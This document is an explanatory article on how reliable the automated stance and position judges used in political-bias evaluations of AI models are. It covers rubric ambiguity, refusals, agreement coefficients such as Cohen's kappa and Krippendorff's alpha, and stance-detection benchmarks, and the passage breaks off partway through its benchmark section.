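# How reliable are the automated stance and position judgments used to evaluate AI models?

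## What stance and position judges do in model evaluations

A stance judge is a program that classifies which side a text takes on a question. Researchers and AI companies use stance judges to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They test whether a model favours one political side, whether its answer changes with the wording or the user, and which values its advice expresses. They automate the judging because one evaluation can produce millions of answers, far more than people could read.

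A text's *stance* is its attitude towards a named *target*, such as a policy, claim, person or group. The stance can be for, against or neither. The evaluator has to choose the target in advance, because one text can favour one target and oppose another. For example, an article that welcomes a road toll but objects to charging ambulance crews is for the toll but against applying it to everyone. A *position score* is a number that places a text on a scale, such as left to right.

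### From question to score

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest evaluations of this kind. It takes 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots and combines them, so a model might be asked for a blog post about AI regulation. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives the post and written instructions, called the *rubric*, and returns one label. Label 1 means the post presents only the favourable side of the issue, 3 means it is neutral or balanced, and 5 means it presents only the unfavourable side. Labels 2 and 4 are for *hedged answers*, which lean one way but qualify the view or mention the other side. A separate label marks refusals. After a check against human labels, this one judge labelled 25.44 million answers from eight models.

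Evaluators then combine the labels. In IssueBench a model has a clear tendency on an issue when at least half of its answers carry the same label, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, adapted the same five-point scale but averages the labels into a lean:

lean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N − 3

Here each s is the label of one answer, N is the number of answers left after dropping refusals, and the result runs from −2 to +2. Chalkidis points out that, because the lean is an average, a lean of zero can come from answers that are all balanced or from one-sided answers that cancel out. Other evaluations report a consistency rate, the share of questions on which the label stays the same when the question is reworded, or an even-handedness score, the share of answer pairs that the judge labels as treating both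 sides alike.

### Why open answers made a judge necessary

Most early evaluations used no judge. Researchers gave models questionnaires written for people and recorded the options the models picked. A common choice was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given this quiz to language models and found that 10 of them pressed the model to choose an option. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a usable answer.

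They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write freely about the same propositions. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself makes the models more likely to agree.

Newer models show a gap too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked seven models matched political questions in both formats, and the two scores fell on the same side of the issue in only 70.6% of cases. The judges may have caused some of that mismatch, since they produced the open-text scores.

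Multiple-choice questions are also unrealistic, since people seldom ask a chatbot to pick one of four options. Chalkidis adds that a model may recognise a questionnaire as a test and answer it as one. Free text avoids both problems but has no answer label to search for, so in their open-answer experiment Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the texts into agree, disagree and neither.

Some evaluators have kept the closed format. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured how far supplied arguments shift models' positions on 107 disputed issues. They required models to choose between position A and position B and identified the choice with a simple text search. This removes the need for a judge but makes the question artificial. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) still uses the Political Compass, in 14 languages, and reports that the LLM judges it tested did not agree reliably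 on subjective properties of the answers.

### What a judge returns, and what kind of program it is

A judge's simplest output is a category, such as for, against or neither. A scale gives finer steps. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three LLM judges, known as a judge panel, score every open answer on a five-point scale, and took the median. In a comparison, the judge sees two answers at once. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sends a model two requests on one topic from opposing political sides, and a grader rates whether the pair of answers is even-handed. This format does not place either answer on a political scale, so two equally enthusiastic essays for opposite sides can pass, as can two equally cautious ones.

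Two kinds of program judge stance in model evaluations. A *stance classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to output a stance label. Feng et al. (2023) and Thapa et al. (2023) used such classifiers to label free-text answers to the Political Compass as agree or disagree. Changing the set of labels usually requires new examples and retraining. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that follows a rubric, so an evaluator can change what it measures by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. That convenience explains much of its popularity, but it also means that the results depend on the rubric's wording.

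### One hedged answer, three labels

Suppose someone asks a model whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, and the model replies:

> Yes, most large cities should. Charges cut traffic, clean the air and bring in money for better buses, and drivers who still need the road get a faster trip. The charges do fall hardest on low-paid shift workers with no other way to get into the city.

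An evaluator who judges by the final recommendation labels the answer *for*. Another judges by the overall picture a reader receives, and uses *for* and *against* only when a text gives about nine-tenths of its space to one side. Nearly a third of this answer deals with the drawback, so that evaluator labels it *neutral*. An evaluator whose scale has a step for qualified support labels it *mostly for*. On a scale from 1 (full support) to 5 (full opposition), the same answer scores 1, 3 and 2, even though none of the evaluators misread it.

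The IssueBench rubric describes label 2 as roughly 90% favourable. Chalkidis lowered that to 75%, and did the same on the opposing side, because answers with a distinct but less lopsided lean would otherwise have been labelled neutral.

Longer rubrics introduce new ambiguities. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the detailed rubric OpenAI uses to grade ChatGPT for political bias, and notes that different political traditions understand terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage" differently. The grader has to apply one interpretation, and the bias score alone doesn't show which.

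### Sentiment, facts and refusals

Stance differs from sentiment, which is the emotional tone of a text. "It is a disgrace that cars still choke this city for free" is angry but favourable to a congestion charge. A judge that relies on tone will mistake such sentences for opposition.

Stance also differs from factual accuracy. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025) distinguishes fact-checking, which applies only to claims that purport to state a fact, from stance detection, which identifies an attitude towards a target. Its example is a pair of conflicting claims, one that combustion engines contribute to global warming and one that sunspots alone cause it. Stance labels are poorly suited to catching this conflict. The distinction is less clear in political answers. A reply can consist entirely of true statements about cleaner air and faster buses and still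 clearly favour one side, so a rubric has to specify whether a one-sided choice of facts counts as a stance.

Refusals cause problems, partly because they are hard to recognise. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which models had failed to pick a questionnaire option. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold opinions, yet only 6 were refusals. In 63 the model went on to argue both sides, and in 22 it argued for one. A judgment based only on the disclaimer would miss these arguments.

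The opposite confusion also occurs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one was neutral in tone but did not engage with the request.

Evaluations commonly drop refusals from the average, which can bias the result. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attached user biographies to their questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating only 59% of the time, and ratings were missing more often for conservative users. They excluded the model from that analysis. An average of the remaining ratings would have underrepresented conservative users.

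### Consistency evaluations and value evaluations

A *consistency evaluation* tests whether a model takes the same position when a question is reworded, translated or asked by a different user. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including the Kashmir dispute and the war in Ukraine. It used five prompting techniques, including counter-arguments, reversed questions and local languages. A second model classified which side each answer took, and the majority label across three paraphrases was recorded as the stance. The stance stayed the same across techniques in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

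A judge used to measure whether a model's position changes must label similar answers the same way, which is different from labeling each one correctly. A judge that always labels mild support as neutral may still show that a stable model is stable. One that labels borderline texts inconsistently will register false changes of position, and one that overuses a single label will miss real changes.

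A *value evaluation* tests which values, opinions or political leanings a model's answers express. The judge's task can be much wider here, because a text can express a value without naming it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and tradition. For each of several thousand personal dilemmas, a model stated which values good advice should encourage or discourage, then wrote the advice. An LLM judge detected which values the advice touched on and labelled each as encouraged, discouraged or neutral. On a subset of 500 dilemmas, GPT-4o's advice scored about 0.45 for matching its stated values, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Rakshit and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the values the model states and the values its advice expresses. Errors by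 the judge would probably also widen the measured gap.

People find this kind of labelling hard too. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators picked the most prominent Schwartz value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and two annotators agreed 62.4% of the time. The texts often support a second reading, so a rubric that requires a single main value causes some of the disagreement.

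### Errors before the judge and errors by the judge

Two kinds of error can make a score wrong. *Elicitation error* occurs when the question prompts an answer that does not represent how the model responds to the issue, and *labelling error* occurs when the judge gives an answer the wrong label.

Chalkidis shows how much the wording of prompts can change a measured lean. He asked GPT 5.4 mini for information about climate change using two sets of prompts, both meant to be neutral. One set used templates containing a fixed phrase about climate change "and the appropriate policy response", and the other was written by a language model and based on real prompts. The lean towards climate urgency was −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with the newly written prompts. The same three judges applied the same rubric to both sets, so most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. The tested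 model seems to have interpreted the fixed phrase as asserting that the problem is severe. Labelling may also account for a little of the gap, because the judges agreed somewhat less on the second set, where the answers hedged more.

The two errors are often mixed together. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and counted how often a model changed sides. In open text, the seven models changed sides in 9.8% of pairs, based on the judge panel's median score. Individual judges' scores gave rates from 7.8% to 20.5%. The judges all scored the same answers to the same prompts, so this range comes entirely from differences between the judges.

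Removing labelling error would still leave a harder problem. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) illustrates it with two Swiss tests. The first is the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The second is a set of 48 real federal referenda, on which eight leading models cast usable votes after reading the official summary. Each reply was a fixed word or phrase, such as *Ja* or *Nein*, so a program could recognise it without an LLM judge.

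For each of the eight models, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-to-right positions with the model's agreement with them. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, where agreement peaked in the centre. The models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referenda. A model's place on the questionnaire also did not predict its direction in the referenda, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

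The comparison is imperfect because the questionnaire has four answer options and a referendum has two, and Barmettler concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. The questionnaire was also only in German, and some models voted differently when the referendum texts were in another national language.

Part of the explanation may be a tendency to reject proposals regardless of their politics. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. Left-wing Swiss parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing on referenda even if its ideology hasn't changed.

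Neither result seems to be an elicitation error, since both instruments use reasonable political questions. Even a perfect judge would return the same two sets of answers, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether the score should describe how a model responds to general policy questions or how it votes on a particular bill.

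## What content analysis requires of a measurement

Content analysis is a social-science method for turning texts into data. People called *coders* read the texts and sort them into categories, following written instructions called a *codebook*. They might do this to find out whether a newspaper favours one candidate. An LLM judge does the same work with a rubric instead of a codebook, so the rules that communication researchers developed for human coders are a reasonable standard for it.

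### Independent coders and a fair sample

*Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) puts those rules into ten guidelines. Researchers first write a codebook, train coders on practice texts and revise the instructions until the coders agree reasonably well. They then run a pilot test on about 30 texts. For the main test, at least two coders independently label the same representative sample, which should contain at least 50 texts or 10% of the collection but rarely needs more than 300. The researchers then calculate agreement separately for each variable, using a coefficient that corrects for chance.

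Each variable needs its own reliability coefficient because an average can hide a low one. If an evaluation labels topic, refusal and stance with coefficients of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, the average is a respectable 0.80 even though the stance labels are unreliable.

Coders have to work independently because their agreement is evidence that the codebook is reliable only if nothing else produced it. Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that researchers inflate agreement when they recruit close acquaintances, let coders discuss the instructions, settle doubts by consensus, or train coders thoroughly without documenting the training. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that coders should be ordinary enough for another team to find similar ones.

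Published research often falls short of this standard. Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses indexed between 1994 and 1998 and found that only 69% reported any reliability figure, and 41% of those gave a figure for at least one specific variable. An LLM judge that misses the standard is therefore not necessarily worse than the human coding behind many published findings.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

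*Stability* is a coder's agreement with their own earlier labels. If a coder labels the congestion-charge answer from the previous section as *for* in March and as *neutral* in April, the coding is unstable.

*Reproducibility* is agreement between coders who independently apply the same instructions. One coder might label that answer by its recommendation and another by its overall balance. Even if each coder always repeated their own label, the coding would not be reproducible.

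*Accuracy* is agreement with a trusted standard, such as labels that a panel of specialists has settled on.

Krippendorff considers reproducibility stronger evidence than stability, and accuracy stronger than both. But testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, which rarely exists for interpretive categories, and coders would be unnecessary if one existed for every text. He therefore recommends reproducibility as the usual test.

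For LLM judges, test–retest agreement measures stability, and agreement between different judges is the closest counterpart to reproducibility. Comparing a judge's labels with human reference labels measures accuracy only if the human labels are trustworthy, which is uncertain for political texts because trained people also disagree about how to label them.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

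Coders can agree perfectly on labels that measure the wrong thing. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, say that showing validity requires reliability, and Lombard and colleagues stress that reliability alone is not enough. Methodologists usually distinguish three kinds of evidence for validity.

*Content validity* means that the categories and instructions cover the whole concept. A rubric that counts only explicit statements of support has low content validity for stance, because a text can favour a road toll through its choice of facts and experts.

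*Criterion validity* means that the labels match a separate measure of the same thing. A researcher could label councillors' speeches about a toll and compare the labels with the councillors' votes. Party discipline also affects votes, so the match would not be perfect, but labels with no relation to the votes would be suspect.

*Construct validity* means that the labels relate to other things as the theory of the concept predicts. For example, people's stance towards a toll should be related to their stance towards other limits on driving. Rewriting a favourable text in an angrier tone should not change its label. If it does, the judge is probably measuring sentiment.

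### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of texts that two coders label alike. But coders can also agree by chance. Two coders who each toss a coin to choose between two labels will agree on about half of the texts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of texts on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. To find Pₑ, the researcher multiplies the two coders' shares for each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

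Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels of the same text. Dₑ is the disagreement that would result if someone pooled all coders' labels and assigned them to the texts at random. Unlike standard kappa, alpha works for any number of coders, incomplete data and ordered scales.

With unordered categories, every disagreement counts the same. For ordered ones, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two labels:

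distance²(c, k) = [(n_c + … + n_k) − (n_c + n_k) / 2]²

Here c and k are the two labels, and each n is the number of times the coders used one of the labels from c to k. Suppose coders used the labels 1 to 5 of a stance scale 20, 40, 80, 40 and 20 times. The distance between 1 and 2 is 60 − 30 = 30, and the distance between 1 and 5 is 200 − 20 = 180. After squaring, a disagreement between full support (1) and full opposition (5) counts 36 times as much as one between full and qualified support (2).

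The choice of which version of alpha to use can change the result a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 with the steps treated as unordered categories and 0.76 with the ordinal version, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

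The appropriate version of alpha depends on how the labels are used. One-step disagreements have little effect on an average position score. But if an evaluation reports the share of answers that are not neutral, its result depends on the step between *neutral* and *mostly for* or *mostly against*. An ordinal alpha can then make the labels look more reliable than they are for that purpose.

### Why 92% agreement can be good or poor

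Suppose two coders label 100 answers and agree on 92. Anthropic has reported the same rate of agreement, 92%, between two models grading even-handedness. Whether 92% is a good result depends on how often each label occurs. The table compares a balanced set of answers with a lopsided one. In both sets, the 8 disagreements split evenly, so each label's total is the same for both coders.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
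|---|---|---|
| Agreed labels | 46 for, 46 against | 88 neutral, 4 slanted |
| Disagreements | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 85.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.46 |

In the balanced set, each coder uses each label 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. In the lopsided set, each coder labels 92 answers neutral and 8 slanted. Chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46.

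The lower figure is fair, because most answers were labelled neutral and the coders often disagreed about which ones were slanted. Each coder called 8 answers slanted, but they agreed on only 4 of them. Anyone studying the slanted answers would find that the second coder rejected half of the first coder's choices. Percent agreement doesn't show this problem. A judge that labelled every answer neutral would also agree with either coder on 92 of the 100 answers, but its kappa would be zero. Lombard and colleagues give a similar example, in which two coders agree on 82% of the texts and kappa is still zero.

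However, the lower kappa can arise even if the coders of the lopsided set are just as careful. If two coders each mislabel about 4.2% of answers, independently of each other and of the correct label, they would on average produce the balanced column of the table on a set that is truly half *for* and half *against*. The same two coders would produce the lopsided column on a set with only about 4 truly slanted answers in 100. Each would find nearly all of the slanted answers but also mislabel about 4 neutral ones as slanted, so about half of their *slanted* labels would be wrong.

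If kappa or alpha is low, an evaluator can find out whether the coders or the texts are responsible by having the coders label an extra set with more slanted answers. Reporting agreement separately for each label also helps. But neither kappa nor alpha shows whether the labels the coders agree on are correct.

Hayes and Krippendorff prefer alpha to kappa because kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. Suppose that in the lopsided set all 8 disagreements run in one direction, so that one coder finds 12 slanted answers and the other finds 4. The coders now differ systematically, yet kappa rises from 0.457 to 0.468. Alpha stays at 0.459 because it uses the pooled frequencies. The increase in kappa is small, but a systematic difference should not raise a reliability score, particularly if the worry is that an automated judge sees slant more readily than people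 do.

Other methodologists also reject alpha's correction for chance agreement. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* describes a review of 22 coefficients by Zhao, Liu and Deng. They found that all 22 rest on unrealistic assumptions about coders, and that alpha has the most. One assumption is that coders guess deliberately and as much as possible. Real coders probably guess only when a text is hard. If so, the formulas overestimate chance agreement on easy texts when most of them get the same label. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater* (2022) suggests that new coefficients may need to estimate chance agreement from how difficult the task is instead of how often each label is used.

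Part of this dispute is about what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016) defines it as the degree of agreement between judges and argues that Krippendorff has redefined it. For Krippendorff, the purpose of measuring reliability is to find out whether the data can be trusted to reflect differences between the texts. If nearly all the texts are neutral, coders can agree very often and still provide little evidence that they can tell a slanted text from a neutral one.

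### The cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.667

Krippendorff's customary cut-offs for a reliability coefficient are 0.800 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Lombard and colleagues cite a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, who concluded that everyone would accept 0.90 and most would accept 0.80 in most situations, but opinions differ widely below that. Researchers often use 0.70 for exploratory work.

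Researchers in language technology adopted the cut-offs along with the coefficients. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis. Many came to treat 0.8 as a guarantee that data were fit for use, which Carletta later criticised. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta showed that machine-learning systems can learn from labels with low reliability as long as the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, a system can learn the pattern, and its measured performance will overstate its real performance.

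A similar objection applies to model evaluations. Random labelling errors across thousands of answers partly cancel out when two models are compared, but a judge that rates one side's arguments as more neutral will distort the comparison however many answers it labels. A single coefficient does not show whether errors are random or favour one side. A judge with an alpha of 0.70 and random errors may therefore be more useful than one with an alpha of 0.85 whose errors favour one side.

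Artstein and Poesio argue that the required level of agreement depends on the purpose of the study. This is sensible, but it also lets researchers choose a lenient standard after seeing their results. The choice of standard can determine whether labels count as reliable. For their own survey, Lombard and colleagues accepted a variable if alpha was at least 0.70 or, failing that, if percent agreement was at least 90%. The lopsided labels in the table above would pass under this rule, despite an alpha of 0.46.

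Sampling error is another problem for a fixed limit. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the coders' pairs of labels 10,000 times and recalculated alpha each time. The estimate of 0.76 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%. These probabilities are more informative than saying that 0.76 falls between 0.70 and 0.80.

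They also reject a common significance test of whether agreement is better than chance, because data can easily pass it and still be far too unreliable to use. The important measure is how far agreement falls short of perfect.

### How the choice of texts changes a coefficient

Some evaluators try to measure a judge's reliability from its own labels, without human labels or a second judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why this can fail. One of the statistics he examined is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which educational researchers use for tests made up of right-or-wrong items. It measures *internal consistency*, the tendency of answers that satisfy one item on a checklist to satisfy the others too:

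KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Because s² is in the denominator, the coefficient falls when the answers have similar totals, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, with a ten-item checklist for each question, so he knew which items each answer satisfied. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable labels for 180 of them, and 4.72% of those labels were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's labels and 0.5231 for the correct labels. A 0.52 here therefore doesn't show how accurate the judge was, because a judge that made no errors would have received almost the same value.

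He then simulated sets of answers that varied more or less in quality. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the average coefficient ranged from 0.01 for the most uniform set to 0.68 for the most varied. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% but the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed (0.451 and 0.457).

The same problem would affect a political-bias rubric made up of yes-or-no items, such as whether an answer uses loaded terms or leaves out the main opposing argument. If a model's answers are all about equally balanced, KR-20 will be low even for an excellent judge, and adding a few partisan answers will raise it. Unlike KR-20, kappa and alpha compare coders, but they also depend on the mix of texts, as the lopsided example shows.

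Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself needs either reference labels or a test in which the instructions vary. Reference labels can also show the direction of the errors. When an answer lacked an item, his judge credited it anyway 10.4% of the time, but when the item was present, the judge missed it only 0.1% of the time. The overall error rate of 4.72% does not show this imbalance. These figures come from one judge and artificial science answers, so they can't be used to estimate how often stance judges err, but the argument about the coefficient does not depend on the subject.

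### Language models measured against the cut-offs

Researchers now apply Krippendorff's limits to language models. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic interviews with refugees. The models had to choose each speaker's main unmet need from nine categories, such as food, physical safety and discrimination. Two experienced human coders first labelled every interview independently. They disagreed on 5.3% of the interviews (alpha = 0.938), and a lead researcher settled those cases. Each model then labelled each interview seven times, and its most common label counted as its answer.

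Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the human labels, six counted as tentative and eight as unreliable. The best configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922. In Krippendorff's terms, this comparison with settled labels tests accuracy, though Marston and colleagues call it inter-rater reliability.

The limits separate some configurations that performed almost identically. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning counted as tentative at 0.672, while a small Gemma 4 model counted as unreliable at 0.664. With 150 interviews, that gap amounts to a different label on about one interview. Changing a model's settings had a far larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 in its basic mode and 0.838 when it reasoned in writing before answering. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the model version, settings and instructions that were tested.

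A high alpha also hid failures on individual categories. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-oss-120b had overall alphas of 0.860 and 0.876, but each correctly labelled fewer than 80% of the 19 interviews in which discrimination was the main need. Models that made this error tended to record the service the speaker had been refused, such as medical treatment. Because the category was small, these errors lowered alpha only slightly. A stance judge could similarly mislabel a minority viewpoint and still reach an acceptable alpha.

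The study is encouraging evidence that the models can follow a codebook, but it tested them on humanitarian needs rather than political positions, and it used artificial interviews. The company behind the study also has an interest in the result because its data-collection platform offers AI-assisted coding.

ContentBench, a public benchmark of coding tasks, is closer to stance judging. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) used it to test 59 mostly low-cost models on 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research. The models sorted the posts into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and statements about procedure. The best models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts, or slightly more. Haman reports percent agreement and the share of each category that the models recognised, but does not apply Krippendorff's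 cut-offs.

These scores come from clear cases. A post entered the benchmark only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and Haman then checked the labels himself. No team of independent human coders labelled the posts. The hedged answers that cause the most trouble in political evaluations would often not get a unanimous label, so a benchmark built this way provides little evidence about them.

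ContentBench also shows why one coefficient is not enough. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, agreed with the reference labels on 76% of the 500 posts in the main set. The five labels are equally common there, so chance agreement is 20% and kappa is 0.70. By the usual standard, that is high enough for tentative conclusions. But the model recognised only 4% of a second set of 500 subtly sarcastic posts, which were chosen because the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread them.

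Kappa would be useless on the second set because every correct label in it is *sarcastic criticism*. A model that recognises 4% of the posts and one that recognises 99% would both have a kappa of zero, so the right measure is the share of posts recognised. Sarcasm matters for stance because it expresses criticism in the words of praise. In the main set, the 59 models recognised an average of 52% of sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93% of posts in every other category.

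In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) judge a model against the level of agreement among human coders instead of a fixed cut-off. They calculate alpha for a group of people, then replace one person's labels with the model's and recalculate. If alpha stays within a narrow margin whichever person is replaced, the model can stand in for a member of the group. Their model passed this test on film ratings but not on statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website.

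This method suits subjective tasks, where even careful people will not reach 0.80. Its weakness is that if the human coders agree poorly, a model can match their consistency without being any better at the task than they are.

### When the coder is a model

The standard assumes that coders are separate people. Running one judge seven times on the same text with the same prompt produces seven labels from a single coder. Agreement between the runs measures stability. High stability is easy to obtain because developers can set a model to give nearly the same output every time. Low stability can still disqualify a model as a coder, as it does Mistral Large 3, which gave a third of the interviews in the humanitarian study two or three different labels over its seven runs.

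Using two different models is better, but they may not be independent either. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. This resembles two of the conditions Krippendorff warns about, coders who know each other well and training that nobody has documented. Suppose two judges both treat every hedged answer as neutral, and hedged answers with a clear lean make up a fifth of the set. Both judges mislabel that fifth, and their agreement does not reveal the error. Adding a third judge that makes the same error and taking the majority label would not help.

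The ContentBench results may reflect this kind of overlap. The four highest-scoring models all belong to Google's Gemini family, and so does one of the three models that set the reference labels. The four may score highest because they are better at the task, because they classify borderline wording the same way as the Gemini model that helped set the labels, or both. The scores do not show how much each explanation contributes.

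Models have one advantage over human coders, who can discuss the codebook among themselves and agree on rules they never write down. A model's rubric and settings are a complete record of its instructions, so another team can repeat the coding exactly as long as the developer still offers the same version of the model. Haman notes that companies often update or withdraw their models. Once a model is gone, other researchers can no longer check its labels by running it again, and the requirement that coders be available elsewhere is no longer met.

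A closer equivalent to a second coder is a judge from a different developer, or the same judge with a reworded rubric, alongside human labels for a sample of the answers. To test rewording, Zhu proposes paraphrasing the instructions while keeping the answers and the checklist fixed, then measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from the phrasing. His simulations suggest that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate.

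## What stance-detection benchmarks show about errors

Agreement coefficients measure how often coders differ, but they don't show which texts cause errors. Computational linguists have studied this with stance-detection benchmarks, which are sets of texts, mostly social media posts, that people have labelled. Researchers score a program by comparing its labels with the human ones.

### How researchers built SemEval-2016

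The best-known benchmark comes from SemEval-2016, a competition for language-processing systems. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko describe how they built it in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016). They chose five targets familiar to Americans: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. They searched for tweets with hashtags that suggested support, opposition or neither, then deleted those hashtags so that a program could not rely on them. At least eight crowd workers judged each tweet.

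The workers could answer that the tweeter supported the target, opposed it or was neutral, or that the tweet gave no clue. They marked fewer than 1% of tweets as neutral, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the last two answers into one label, *neither*. Nearly all the tweets with that label therefore lack evidence of a stance, and very few weigh both sides the way a chatbot often does.

On average, 73.1% of the workers chose a tweet's most common label. Mohammad and colleagues kept only tweets on which at least 60% of workers agreed, which removed 28% of the tweets and raised the average to 81.85%. Like the posts in ContentBench, the remaining tweets are clearer than those an evaluator would see in practice, so scores on them are probably too high.

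### What the usual score leaves out

SemEval's score is based on F1, which combines two kinds of error for one label:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the label *favor*, TP is the number of favourable texts that the system labels correctly, FP is the number of other texts that it labels *favor*, and FN is the number of favourable texts that it misses. F1 runs from 0 to 1, but researchers often report it multiplied by 100, as in the figures below. The SemEval score is the average of F1 for *favor* and F1 for *against*. The best of 19 teams reached 67.8, and Mohammad and colleagues later reached 70.3 with a simpler system.

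The average excludes F1 for *neither*. Neutral texts still affect the average, because a neutral text labelled *favor* counts as a false positive, but the penalty is small when neutral texts are rare.

StanceEval 2026, a competition on Arabic tweets, ranks its entries by the same score. One of its test sets has 352 tweets about women driving (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026, *StanceEval 2026*). The published percentages correspond to 158 labelled *favor*, 160 *against* and 34 *none*. Suppose a system labels every *favor* and *against* tweet correctly but never uses *none*, and splits those 34 tweets evenly between the other two labels. Its F1 would be 316/333, or 94.9, for *favor* and 320/337, or 95.0, for *against*. The winning entry scored 89.9, so this system would have won without labelling any neutral tweet correctly. If F1 were averaged over all three labels, it would score only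 63.3.

### Ignoring the target

A stance depends on the target, but a classifier can often score well using only the text. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) notes that most published work on SemEval-2016 trained a separate model for each target. Because the target never changes, such a model doesn't need to learn what it means. A single model trained on all the targets can also rely on shortcuts. If religious tweets are nearly always paired with the target "atheism", religious words are enough to predict *against*.

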